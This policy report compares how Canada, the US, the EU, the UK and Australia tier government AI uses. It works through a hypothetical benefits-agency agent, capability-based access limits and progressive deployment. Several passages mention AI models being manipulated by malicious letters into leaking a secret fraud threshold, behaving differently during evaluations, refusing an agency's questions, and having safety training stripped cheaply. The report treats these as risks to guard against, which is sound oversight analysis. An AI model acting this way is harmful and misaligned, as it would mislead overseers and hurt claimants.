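M-25-21 has no score and, in effect, two tiers. Under Vought's definition, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
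- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including information the government has marked as sensitive or classified.

A use can be high-impact even if a human oversees it. The memorandum also lists 15 groups of purposes that it presumes to be high-impact. One group covers deciding requests for critical benefits, determining whether people remain eligible, detecting fraud and imposing penalties. An official who thinks a use in one of these groups is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. The classification depends heavily on the phrase "a principal basis", which the memorandum doesn't define.

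High-impact uses require seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects real use.
2. Complete an impact assessment.
3. Monitor performance and harmful effects.
4. Train the people who operate the system.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
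7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

An agency that can't inspect a commercial model's code or training data still has to test it, for instance by querying the service and observing the outputs. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI function.

The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a specific system if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer doesn't need agreement from anyone outside the agency, but must write down the reasons, renew the waiver each year, report it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) within 30 days and publish a summary. The second ground is broad enough to cover many practices that are merely inconvenient, so publication is probably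 the main restraint on its use.

Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency should follow the minimum practices where practicable. Canada is stricter and requires a full assessment for any pilot that contributes to decisions about real clients, who lose as much if a payment is stopped during a pilot as they would after the official launch.

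### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, binds both companies and public bodies. It lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, public services, policing, migration and the courts. The last four concern governments most directly. The entry on benefits covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it.

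A listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because the system performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes their data to evaluate aspects of their lives, such as their finances or behaviour. The provider, normally the organisation that develops the system, decides whether the exception applies and must document its reasoning.

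The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical records and design the system so that humans can oversee it. Organisations that use the system must assign competent people to that oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs and tell people when it makes or assists decisions about them. If the benefits agency builds its own agent, it has both sets of duties.

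Public bodies must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first using most high-risk systems. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the assessment must describe human oversight, internal governance and arrangements for complaints. It must also identify the groups of people affected and the specific harms they might suffer. The public body then notifies a regulator of the results, but doesn't need its permission to proceed. Compared with the American assessment, this one more clearly requires an agency to consider more than its own performance targets, but in both, the body that wants the system judges how serious the harms are.

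None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Other laws still apply, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. DLA Piper says European data protection authorities insist on meaningful human involvement, so a caseworker who clicks "approve" without looking would not be enough.

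### The United Kingdom and Australia

The UK relies more on guidance and disclosure than on tiers. Central government departments must publish a record, in a public register, for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals directly with the public. The record describes the tool and how people oversee it, but publishing it does not place the tool in a class with fixed duties. Departments were slow to comply. In March 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that the register had only 33 records as of that January. It has grown since, but the slow start suggests that a duty to publish achieves little if departments face no consequences for ignoring it.

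Australia's approach is closer to Canada's. Version 2.0 of its policy for responsible use of AI in government, which took effect in December 2025, introduced impact assessments for uses that meet certain criteria. Officials rate the risks as low, medium or high by judging likelihood and consequence rather than by calculating a fixed points total, and higher ratings lead to more senior oversight. This lets assessors consider factors that a questionnaire would miss, but makes the result harder for outsiders to reproduce.

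### The benefits agent under three systems

The benefits agency's plan combines several tasks, and the three systems classify some of them differently. The table shows the most likely classifications, assuming an AI model does each task.

| Task | Canada | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route a letter to a team | Possibly in scope | Probably not high-impact | Probably exempt as a narrow procedural task |
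| Summarise a file for an eligibility decision | In scope | High-impact if the summary is a principal basis for the decision | Possibly exempt as preparation, but not if it profiles the claimant |
| Propose a payment for a caseworker to approve | In scope | Presumed high-impact | High-risk |
| Stop a payment without human approval | In scope, but not allowed at Levels III and IV | Presumed high-impact, but allowed with safeguards | High-risk, and restricted by the GDPR |

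The Canadian, US and EU rules differ most in how they treat the summary. Suppose it leaves out a doctor's letter and the caseworker refuses a disability payment as a result. Canada's directive applies because the summary supported the decision. A US agency could argue that the caseworker relied mainly on the file itself, and an EU provider could argue that the system only did preparatory work. Whether either argument holds depends on how caseworkers use the summary. Someone with 200 files and a backlog may read only the summary, which makes it a principal basis for the decision regardless of the agency's policy. The agency could find out by checking how often caseworkers open the original documents before they decide.

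The three also differ over whether the agent may stop a payment by itself. Canada forbids this at the two highest levels, but an agent with a lower score could do it. M-25-21 requires suitable oversight and, where appropriate, an appeal, but does not reserve the final decision for a human. In the EU, the strictest limit comes from data protection law, not the AI Act.

Every tiering system puts letter routing at or near the bottom, which exposes a shared weakness. An agent that only routes letters could avoid the American and European high-risk duties even if its account can open all 10 million claimant files. Canada's data questions capture some of the risk from this access, and security and privacy rules apply separately everywhere. Still, an agency shouldn't treat a low tier as permission to give an AI system broad access.

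### National security systems

M-25-21 does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system. US law defines these roughly as systems for intelligence, military command or weapons, systems critical to military or intelligence missions, and systems that handle classified information. Routine business software, such as payroll, does not count as a national security system just because a military department runs it.

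The exclusion therefore depends on the system, not the department. The US Department of Defense must follow the minimum practices for any high-impact AI outside its national security systems. However, Vought exempts it from listing individual uses in the public inventory, so outsiders can do little to check its compliance. The intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices, although the memorandum encourages them to comply.

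For the excluded systems, the memorandum refers to other policies, including the Defense Department's responsible AI strategy, the ethics principles of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. These three date from 2020 to 2023, before the Defense Department opened its platform for building agents. Directive 3000.09 requires senior review of certain weapons, but none of the three sorts ordinary office uses of AI into tiers with fixed duties. A White House framework of October 2024 set out prohibited and high-impact uses of AI for national security, but the memorandum doesn't mention it.

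In practice, the most concrete limits on these systems are security authorisations, such as the Impact Levels described earlier. An authorisation for secret data determines where a system may run and how well its network must be protected. It does not require anyone to test whether the system misidentifies people or to let them appeal. An appeal may be impossible where the target of an intelligence operation can't know about it, but this does not justify skipping testing before deployment or independent review inside the agency.

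Canada's directive also excludes national security systems, but the government asks departments to comply with every requirement except those that could reasonably be expected to harm national security. A department might, for example, keep a system's details secret but still test it for bias. This advice is not binding, but it is a better starting point than a complete exclusion because the department has to justify each omission. The EU AI Act, by contrast, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

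### What US agencies did by the deadline

Agencies' compliance plans, due in the autumn of 2025, gave the first signs of how they would handle M-25-21. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20 plans. All but three described a process for granting waivers, but no agency said it had approved one. The Department of Transportation had a committee to advise on whether uses were high-impact, and the Department of Energy had a working group with a checklist. Some small agencies reported no high-impact uses.

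After the 3 April 2026 deadline, FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared the replies with the agencies' public inventories. The resulting article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, is the best public record of compliance in the weeks after the deadline. It is not an audit, because the reporters could see whether an agency had filled in a field about testing but not whether the testing was any good. The article describes only 15 of the 28 agencies by name, so it can't be used to calculate an overall compliance rate.

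The Department of Veterans Affairs reported more high-impact uses than any other agency described. It filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed uses, including software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. The department retired four deployed uses or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage, which took about 4% of its deployed high-impact uses outside the requirements.

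Other agencies complied by reclassifying systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. The Environmental Protection Agency's one remaining deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements.

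Some inventories did not match what spokespeople said. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and that no one had completed the independent review. The State Department listed no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The General Services Administration said it had not needed to stop any use, but its inventory did not sort uses by risk, so outsiders could not tell how many of its uses the rules covered.

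FedScoop described only one waiver, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Energy Department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review. However, the inventory rated the tool as not high-impact, and tools with that rating don't need a waiver. The rating may have been a mistake, or the laboratory may have followed the practices voluntarily.

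Five departments had neither replied nor posted an updated inventory: Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security. The gap at Homeland Security matters most, because it uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs taken during law enforcement operations. The department had been operating in a limited way during a partial government shutdown of more than 50 days. But agencies had a year's notice of the deadline, and the Biden administration had imposed similar practices in March 2024. Transportation's compliance plan had described one of the more thorough review processes, so a detailed plan is evidently weak evidence that an agency will meet the deadline.

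### Whether agencies rate their own systems too low

Agencies have an incentive to rate their systems as low risk, because a high rating means delay, expense and possibly losing the system, while a low one has almost no drawback for the agency unless somebody checks. The people who classify systems are often those who want them. Someone in ESDC's benefits branch completed both of the department's questionnaires. In US agencies, the chief AI officer must promote the adoption of AI and also oversee the classification of uses and grant the waivers. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of AI systems, observes that the effectiveness of impact assessments depends on institutional incentives and on how agencies carry out the assessments.

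The reclassifications are consistent with this objection but don't prove it. Copilot for Microsoft 365 is a general office assistant, and most of what it produces is probably not a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, so Energy's checklist may have led to a more accurate rating. But the assistant could also summarise a personnel file before a dismissal, and that use would be high-impact. A single rating for all of a general tool's uses is likely to be too high or too low for some of them. It would be better to rate the uses separately, though this is much more work when thousands of people use the tool in different ways.

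In Canada's published assessments, one changed answer was worth three of about 30 points, which shows how sensitive a rating can be to individual answers. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* also warns that scores can create risks of their own through error or misinterpretation. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted only 22 of these assessments by August 2024, more than four years after the directive began to cover new systems. The directive now binds about 97 institutions. Many institutions may have had no qualifying system, or some may have wrongly decided that their systems were out of scope and so published no score for anyone to question.

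The main reply is that the tiers still led agencies to withdraw some uses. Besides the four at Veterans Affairs, the State Department retired one high-impact use it had been piloting. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements, and NASA said it had removed such uses. This is more than most voluntary guidance achieves, probably largely because the rules set a fixed deadline and required agencies to stop non-compliant uses.

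But the evidence is thin, because FedScoop doesn't identify the four uses or explain why the department withdrew them. Some may have been failing projects that would have ended anyway, and a use that moves back to pre-deployment can return later. More importantly, the rule to stop applies only to uses that an agency has already rated high-impact, so it affects careful agencies that rate honestly and then fall short, but not those that rated their systems too low in the first place. Both the objection and the reply can therefore be right, since tiers can work for uses rated high-impact even if agencies wrongly rate other uses lower.

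Publication helps with this. FedScoop could point out the gap at NASA only because the agency had posted its inventory, and anyone can compare ESDC's two questionnaires. But outsiders can judge only what an agency has written down. A stronger check would be to give someone outside the project access to the systems and have them re-rate a random sample of uses.

The sample needn't be large. Suppose the benefits agency rates 90 of its AI uses as low-risk and nine of those ratings are wrong. A reviewer who examined 20 of the 90 at random would have about a 91% chance of including at least one of the nine. Finding one wrong rating would justify looking at the other 70, and expecting a review would give staff a reason to rate the systems properly the first time.

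## Matching access to a system's capability and autonomy

Even a correct rating of a use does not cover what else the system could do. The benefits agency could route its letters with a small classifier or with a general model that can also write software and look for weaknesses in networks, and both would be in the same low tier. But someone who took over the general model could use those abilities inside the agency, limited only by the model's tools and permissions.

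A capability tier sets access limits by what a system can do. It should apply to the whole configured system, including its safeguards, tools and data, because organisations can set up one model in very different ways. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares what AI companies sell with what they use themselves. Customers get a model trained to refuse harmful requests, with content filters and logged access. Staff may get a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, and some can rewrite its standing instructions or let it run code and start other AI systems. A government department makes similar choices when it buys a model and connects it to its own networks.

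### How developers tier access

OpenAI restricts particular functions of a model that is otherwise widely available. On 1 September 2026 it named its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, as its first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Most customers can use Astra for reports and ordinary programming, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, such as work on breaking into networks. OpenAI's release notice, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

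Anthropic released one model under two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In its June 2026 system card for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This risk is a good reason not to offer every customer the version with lighter safeguards.

A government may qualify for several of these tiers at once. Its press office needs only the ordinary version, while its network defenders may be able to justify a less restricted one. The developer can decide which organisations get the less restricted version, but the government still has to decide which of its own staff may use it.

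### Access inside a government

An agency can divide access by role, clearance, purpose and function. The simplest division is by role, so a caseworker may use the drafting assistant and a security engineer may use the model that searches software for weaknesses. Clearance adds a check on the person. Purpose ties access to a particular task, so the engineer opens a session under a numbered work order and loses access when the order closes. Function determines which of the model's abilities the agency switches on. For example, it might let the model review code but not run it.

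The agency should allow only what all four permit. Suppose an engineer at the benefits agency has the right role and clearance, and a work order to check the claims website. She could use the weakness-finding function on a test copy of that website for a week. She could not use it on the payroll system, even with the same role and clearance, because her work order does not cover payroll.

The same rule should apply to agents that act for staff. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), told a conference on 21 October that agents should not automatically inherit the access rights of the employees who use them. "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," he said. An employee may have rights left over from several past projects, and an agent that inherits them could use all of them at once.

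### Two proposals for tiered access

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes tiered access to AI inside the companies that develop the most advanced systems. A technical team would test each system before staff could use it. An independent board would then decide whether to deploy it, who may use it and for what. At a minimum, selected staff with security clearance, such as security researchers, would have full access, and others, such as sales teams, would have limited access or none. Permissions would narrow as systems became more capable. The rules would also cover AI systems that use other AI systems.

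In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose tiers of access for society as a whole. Systems for learning would be open to everyone but deliberately limited in capability. Systems for research and development would require registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. The most capable (frontier) systems would go only to vetted organisations, with full logging. Each system would be assessed on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record, then placed in the highest tier that any of these four factors indicates. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to certify the tiers because developers who rate themselves face no outside check.

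MAIAM would therefore determine whether the benefits agency may have a frontier system, and rules like those of Stix and colleagues would determine which of its 3,000 caseworkers may use it. The proposals also differ on what triggers a restriction. Stix and colleagues use tripwires, which require action only when a test finds a dangerous capability. This avoids restricting harmless systems, but dangerous capabilities that the tests miss go unrestricted. Toh and Jain's rule is more cautious, since "purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands". An agency that used a frontier model only to draft letters would have to meet the conditions of the top tier. This gives the agency a good reason to choose a smaller model, but if only a frontier model drafts well enough, the restrictions may do more harm than good.

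### Testing the premises

The case for capability tiers holds only if potential harm rises with capability, tasks differ in how much capability they need, somebody can enforce the limits, and a tier set during testing stays valid in use.

A more capable system can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it works against its operator. But greater capability can also reduce the harm from ordinary mistakes, so an agency that chooses a weak model just to stay in a low tier could make things worse.

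Capability is also hard to judge from the model alone, because a model can improve when it is given more computing power while it works. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this improvement "inference gain". With one technique of this kind, a small Qwen model performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. An agency that restricts its large model but lets staff run a small one with unlimited computing power may therefore leave them with more capability than it intended.

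Tasks differ in the capability they need, at least in office work. The benefits agency could let a classifier sort the clear letters and pass the 5% it is unsure about to a stronger model, which would then read 5,000 letters a year instead of 100,000. This is less true in security work, because defenders often need the same functions as attackers. Tiered access there mostly limits how many people have those functions.

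How access tiers can be enforced depends on who runs the model. A company that hosts its own model can monitor use, slow it down or revoke access, but it can't do this for copies that others download. Toh and Jain cite researchers who spent less than $200 on computing to remove the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a downloadable model from Meta. Governments still have good reasons to run models on their own hardware, since citizens' data stays in-house and no supplier can switch the system off, but they then have to enforce the tiers themselves.

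Agencies shouldn't rely on a model to limit its own access. At an October conference, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal recommended a gateway outside the model that monitors inputs and outputs and can cut off access to resources. "You can't expect the model to protect itself," he said, according to MeriTalk. His company has a commercial interest in this advice, but it is consistent with the case for checking tool calls before the software carries them out.

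### Asset gain and upgrades

The premise that a tier stays valid in use is the weakest of the four. Developers test models with their own data and equipment, but governments have assets that developers don't. Asset gain is the increase in what a model can do when someone combines it with restricted assets that its testers lacked. Goemans and colleagues' examples of these assets include undisclosed software vulnerabilities, data on non-public pathogens and government-only cyber ranges, which are networks for practising attacks. A model that can't break into a well-defended network by itself might succeed with a list of unpublished flaws.

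The size of the effect is unknown, largely because the assets are secret. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training computation would. The gain can therefore be large, but this research is weak evidence about any particular government archive.

The benefits agency has restricted assets too. Suppose its fraud team investigates claims only when undeclared income passes a secret threshold. A model that knows only the published rules can't help a dishonest claimant much. If it can also read the threshold, a well-worded letter might get it to reveal how much income a person can safely leave undeclared. The developer could not have tested for this, because it never had the threshold. The agency should therefore treat the developer's rating as a minimum and test the system again with its own data connected.

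A system's tier can also go out of date when the supplier replaces the model or the agency adds tools or data. Kwon and Casper found a similar problem in California's and New York's laws on frontier AI. Both require quarterly summaries of internal use, but neither defines which changes require a new disclosure between summaries.

Frequent upgrades could make it impossible for the benefits agency to test the system on live work. The agency needs 30,000 letters to check the rate of wrong payments, and that many take about three and a half months to arrive. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, the agency never finishes testing any version. It could require the supplier to keep one version running for a year. It could also run each new version on stored letters in a test copy, which is faster but won't show how the system handles new kinds of letter.

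### Whether the vendor or the state sets the limits

A developer's limits on how its model is used can also apply to governments that buy it. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War went to court over such limits. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the department in July 2025, and later began negotiating to put its model Claude on GenAI.mil. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the department asked in January 2026 for "unrestricted use" for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

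Anthropic holds that Claude is not ready for safe use in either of the two excepted areas, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the military must make operational decisions. He said the two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

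The government holds that a supplier should not have this say. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. President Trump said the country would never let the company dictate how its military fights. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that filed a brief supporting the government, argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. In its view, a vendor that can withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

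On 27 February and 3 March 2026, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record for these actions "slim" and struck down the designation made under a military procurement statute. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements.

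On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute in the California case concerns the risk from an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person". The government had already abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment, but the majority accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that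 Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The majority found no causal link between the designation and the company's speech. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the California injunction blocks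 the wider designation, but the department may exclude Anthropic from its own contracts.

Neither ruling settles who ought to set limits on a model. The California court decided whether the government had used its powers lawfully. The D.C. Circuit decided whether the defence secretary's judgement of the risk was reasonable, and Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, report that the court considered balancing the risks of new technology to be his responsibility. The two sides' arguments address different problems. A model can perform badly at a lawful use, and the developer may know this best. But voters can't remove a company's managers, and commanders can't plan operations around a system that might refuse partway through.

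Whichever side prevails, an agency should know a supplier's limits before it depends on the model. If the contract states them, the agency can arrange another way to do the excluded work, which it can't do if it learns of a limit only when the model refuses.

### Officials with the widest access

Tiering gives the most powerful functions to a few people, and in government these are often the people outsiders can check least, as the exemptions for intelligence and defence in M-25-21 show. An official with a lightly restricted model could use it to identify a journalist's source or profile a political opponent. The colleagues most likely to notice would have clearance for the same programme and might have reasons to keep quiet.

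In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest several checks to reassure rival states that the US would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Some of these checks would also protect people in the US. The government would adopt formal rules on how it uses AI and give as few people as possible access to models with their built-in guarantees removed. It would also monitor and audit such removals, and use a public process to change the document that defines how a model should behave.

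Patell and Guest also address Special Access Programs, which protect the Defense Department's most sensitive technology. If the defence secretary waives normal reporting for a programme, only the chair, the ranking member and two staff members of each relevant congressional committee receive the information. Patell and Guest suggest barring such waivers for any programme derived from AI. This would help with secret weapons but would not affect an ordinary office agent. They acknowledge that announcing the rule could signal that new weapons are coming.

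These measures offer only modest protection. Patell and Guest expect formal usage rules to only slightly deter a government that wants to break its word, and they warn that leaders' intentions may change once they have overwhelming power. Stix and colleagues propose an oversight board that could review usage every day, and suggest that government officials might sit on it as systems become more dangerous. Such a board makes sense for a company, but it provides little independence when the user is the government. An inspector or judge outside the chain of command would be better. At least, officials with the widest access should not be able to delete the record of their use. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise holding every request to delete logs until a human has reviewed it. The reviewer should be someone other than the user.

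### Autonomy as a second scale

An access tier should also depend on how much the system does before a person looks at its work. Toh and Jain use five levels of autonomy:

- Level 0: the system only responds to direct prompts.
- Level 1: it uses tools within a single turn, and a human confirms.
- Level 2: it carries out plans with several steps and human checkpoints.
- Level 3: it works for extended periods with delegated authority over outside actions.
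- Level 4: it can acquire resources, create sub-agents or change its own deployment.

Capability and autonomy can vary separately. A frontier model that only answers questions is at autonomy level 0, while a crude program that issues refunds overnight may be at level 3. Toh and Jain move systems at levels 3 and 4 towards the top tier because autonomy multiplies the consequences of each failure.

Suppose the benefits agent makes 400 payments a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong. If a caseworker checks every payment before it goes out, they should catch most of the mistakes. If someone reviews the payments only at the end of each five-day week, 2,000 will already have gone out, and on average two will be wrong. If the agent has been misreading a new form, most of the 2,000 could be wrong. More frequent checks limit this damage even if the model does not improve.

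### Progressive deployment

Because tests before launch leave so much uncertain, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend progressive deployment. An organisation starts with narrow access and little autonomy, then widens or withdraws them as evidence comes in. In practice, an agency could proceed as follows:

1. Measure how accurately and quickly staff do the task now.
2. Try the agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes do no harm.
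3. Give it real work with few permissions and full human review.
4. Write down in advance which results would justify the next stage and which would end the current one.
5. Widen either access or autonomy, but not both at once, so that the cause of any new fault is easier to find.
6. Repeat the tests after every change, and go back a stage if the agent fails them.

The evidence for widening access should cover enough cases to reveal rare errors and include deliberate attempts to trick the agent. A low rate of rejected proposals is not enough, because caseworkers may be approving everything without reading it. The agency could test this by planting 100 wrong proposals among the real ones. A low rejection rate would be good evidence if caseworkers caught 95 of them, but not if they caught 40.

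The cyber agencies warn that agents based on large language models may behave differently during evaluations. A good record under full review is therefore weaker evidence of what an agent will do when nobody checks each step.

Withdrawing access should take less evidence than widening it, because wrongly restricting an agent mostly causes delay. One successful manipulation or unauthorised action should be enough. The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and default settings that make it stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when human approval is needed. A new model or data source should also be a reason to reduce access, because the system's good record predates the change.

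All this requires a fallback. The agencies suggest keeping earlier versions to return to and designing systems that still partly work when some functions fail. An agency also needs staff who can do the task by hand. If the benefits agency has reassigned everyone who used to process letters, it may keep a faulty agent running because it would otherwise be unable to pay anybody.

Another reason for a fallback is that an agency can lose a model that works well, as the dispute over Claude showed. On 27 February, Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, although he also announced a six-month phase-out. A fallback would also reduce the danger, which worried the Pentagon, of a model refusing a task during an operation.

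### Keeping a person involved

Officials disagree about how much human involvement agencies can sustain. MeriTalk reported that, at the October conference, Rojas questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step as they expand their use of AI, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He wanted tools to do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring as safeguards. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, took the stricter view that the "human has always to be in the loop". These were individuals' remarks at a conference and may not represent their departments' policies.

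The two positions may be closer than they sound, because Rojas objected to a person at every step, and Phogat did not say how many steps a person must check. How much checking is practical depends on how many actions there are and how long each check takes. If a caseworker needs five minutes to check the final result for each of the benefits agency's 100,000 letters a year, the work takes about 8,300 hours, or roughly five full-time staff. An agency with 3,000 caseworkers can hardly claim that this is impossible. But if an agent monitors a network and examines a million events a day, no department could check each event by hand.

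Access should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A person should approve actions that are hard to reverse, even if this is slow, while monitoring may be enough for actions that staff can easily undo. Border officers' decisions can affect whether someone enters the country, which may explain some of Phogat's caution. But a human check helps only if the reviewer has the time and information to disagree with the system. An agency that can't provide both should give the agent less to do.

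### Four stages for the benefits agent

The benefits agency could introduce its agent in four stages. The thresholds below are invented, and a real agency would set them according to the harm its own mistakes cause.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Human check | Evidence for moving on | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafting | Draft replies from text a caseworker supplies, without opening files | The caseworker edits and sends each reply | Fewer than 2% of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error | More than 5% contain a serious error |
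| 2. Reading | Open the file for the current letter and summarise it | The caseworker checks the documents and decides | Caseworkers catch 95% of planted errors | The agent opens any other file |
| 3. Proposing | Propose a payment | The caseworker approves each payment beforehand | 3,000 proposals in a row are correct | The agent sends a payment without approval |
| 4. Small payments | Pay up to $50 without prior approval, with a limit of $5,000 a day | A caseworker reviews each payment by the next working day | No further stage is planned | A letter manipulates the agent, or the supplier changes the model |

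Only the first stage clearly fits the cyber agencies' advice on low-risk tasks. The agent reads claimants' files from the second stage onward, so the agency using it has to justify departing from that advice. The legal duties also grow once the agent proposes payments.

If 3,000 proposals in a row are correct, the agency can be about 95% confident that the error rate for ordinary letters is below one in 1,000. At one in 1,000, an agency making 100 payments of $50 a day would make an average of one wrong payment every ten working days. Hostile letters could cause far more errors, but the daily limit caps the loss at $5,000 before the next review if ordinary software outside the model enforces it. The software should also stop new payments if a review is late.

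At the fourth stage the agent may make payments but not reduce or stop them. The agency can absorb or recover a mistaken $50 payment, but a household whose payment stops may miss its rent. This stage probably counts as level 3 on Toh and Jain's scale, because the agent has delegated authority over outside actions. The level doesn't depend on the size of each action, though, and this stage is acceptable largely because of the payment limits.

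The fourth stage saves little staff time, since a caseworker still reviews every payment. Its main benefit is that claimants get small sums a day or so sooner. If that makes little difference to them, the agency should stay at the third stage.

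## Limiting the data an AI system can reach

At the second stage of the benefits agency's plan, the agent may open only the file for the current letter. Instructing the model to follow this limit can't guarantee that it will, because it may misread the instruction, or a letter containing malicious instructions may override it. The agency therefore has to build the limit into the accounts, databases and contracts around the model. It also has to know which limit it wants, because four different rules apply to data and people often confuse them.

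### Four rules about data

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation means collecting and using no more data than the purpose requires. Under the need-to-know principle, people may see information only if their work requires it, even if they have the necessary clearance.

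The principle of least privilege limits each user and program to the permissions its job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a founding paper of computer security, and gave the military's need-to-know rule as an example. Least privilege is broader than need to know because it also covers actions, such as deleting a file or sending money.

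| Rule | What it limits | How the benefits agency could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Reasons for using data | It trains a fraud detector on medical letters sent in for disability claims |
| Data minimisation | Amount of data | It collects five years of bank statements when one month would settle the claim |
| Need to know | Who sees the data | A caseworker with full clearance reads a neighbour's file |
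| Least privilege | Permissions | An agent that only reads files can also delete them |

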